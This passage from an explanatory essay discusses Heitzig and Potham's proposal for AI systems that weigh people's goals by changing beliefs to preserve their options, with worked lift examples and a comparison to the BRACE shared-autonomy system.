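Almost anyone can write a resignation letter, but whether they can leave their job depends on their savings, their children, their visa and their chances of finding other work. As with the painful climb, there is no sharp line between being unable to leave and not wanting to leave enough. An AI can't ask someone to resign as a test, and it can't work out how many people were able to leave from records of who did. If 10% of a company's staff leave in a year, perhaps only 20% were able to and half of them wanted to, or perhaps everyone was able to and only 10% wanted to.

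Speaking up is difficult to test for a different reason, which is that asking someone to speak can remove the obstacle the test is meant to detect. A junior employee may say nothing in a meeting because she agrees with her manager, or because she expects to be punished for disagreeing. If an AI running the meeting asks for her opinion and she gives it, she has shown that she can speak when invited, but she may still be unable to speak without an invitation.

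Heitzig and Potham's model can represent such obstacles because it includes people's habits and their expectations of one another, both of which reflect social norms. They call these the only significantly "semantically loaded" parts of the model, meaning that an AI has to understand what the behavior means to people, beyond its physical effects. Habits and expectations hardly affect whether someone can reach a shelf, but they may be the whole reason an employee stays silent. Heitzig and Potham point out that language models already understand social norms, which should help, but an AI can't work out what this employee has learned to expect from this manager from a general understanding of offices.

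An AI has to separate what people want from what they can do whenever it relies on everyday behavior, which is most of the evidence it has about many of the freedoms people care most about. It can avoid this when it can measure the body or set the task itself.

### Weighting goals by a changing belief

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle way. The AI would start out ignorant of a person's goals, form beliefs about them from what the person does, and give more weight to the goals it thinks likely. The plain sum in their formula would become an average:

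*W* = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*) *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

Here *p*(*g*) is the AI's current probability that the person has goal *g*. If the AI learned quickly, it would behave like an ordinary assistant that infers goals and serves them, but if it learned slowly or forgot quickly, it would stay close to pure empowerment.

If we ignore delay and count only the two rooms as goals, the value of a lift for Ben depends on how likely the AI thinks he is to want room B. The lift is worth 0.15 bits at 10%, 1 bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 90%. Valuing lifts this way seems sensible when there is money for only one, since it favors people who probably want to use it.

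The AI could misjudge what Ben wants if it forms its beliefs before it knows what he can do. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that he wants room B, and assumes that he can climb and picks the right route for his goal 88% of the time. After he takes the ramp twice, the probability falls to 2%. If he then mentions that he can't climb stairs, his two trips were no evidence about his goal, and the AI should go back to 50%. If it corrects only its estimate of his ability and leaves the probability at 2%, it will value the lift at 0.03 bits. An AI that used the middle way would therefore have to estimate wants and abilities together, and revise each estimate when it learned about the other.

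Even correct beliefs about Ben's goals could disadvantage him if he had stopped wanting to see room B because he couldn't get there. The AI could protect him by never letting the probability it assigns to any goal fall below some minimum. With a minimum of 10%, his lift would always be worth at least 0.15 bits. Choosing the minimum means deciding how much an option is worth to someone who doesn't seem to want it, which data about Ben can't settle.

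Heitzig and Potham have not tested the middle way, but *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a related system, BRACE, which shares control of a machine with a person. One part of its neural network estimates the probability of each possible goal from the person's inputs, and another uses those probabilities to decide how much help to give, on a scale from 0 to 1. BRACE shows that an AI can act on an uncertain belief about a person's goals without first settling on a single goal. However, it uses that belief to decide how much to help, not to value options the person isn't using.

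Heitzig and Potham mention another combination, in which the AI infers what its user wants and helps them get it, but only in ways that don't reduce people's power in the long run. Ana's AI could then learn that she likes room A and take her there, as long as it didn't remove the stairs. This would protect options that nobody is using. But the AI would still need to know who can use the stairs, and a strict version of the rule might stop it from helping with a decision that permanently narrows someone's choices, such as having a child.
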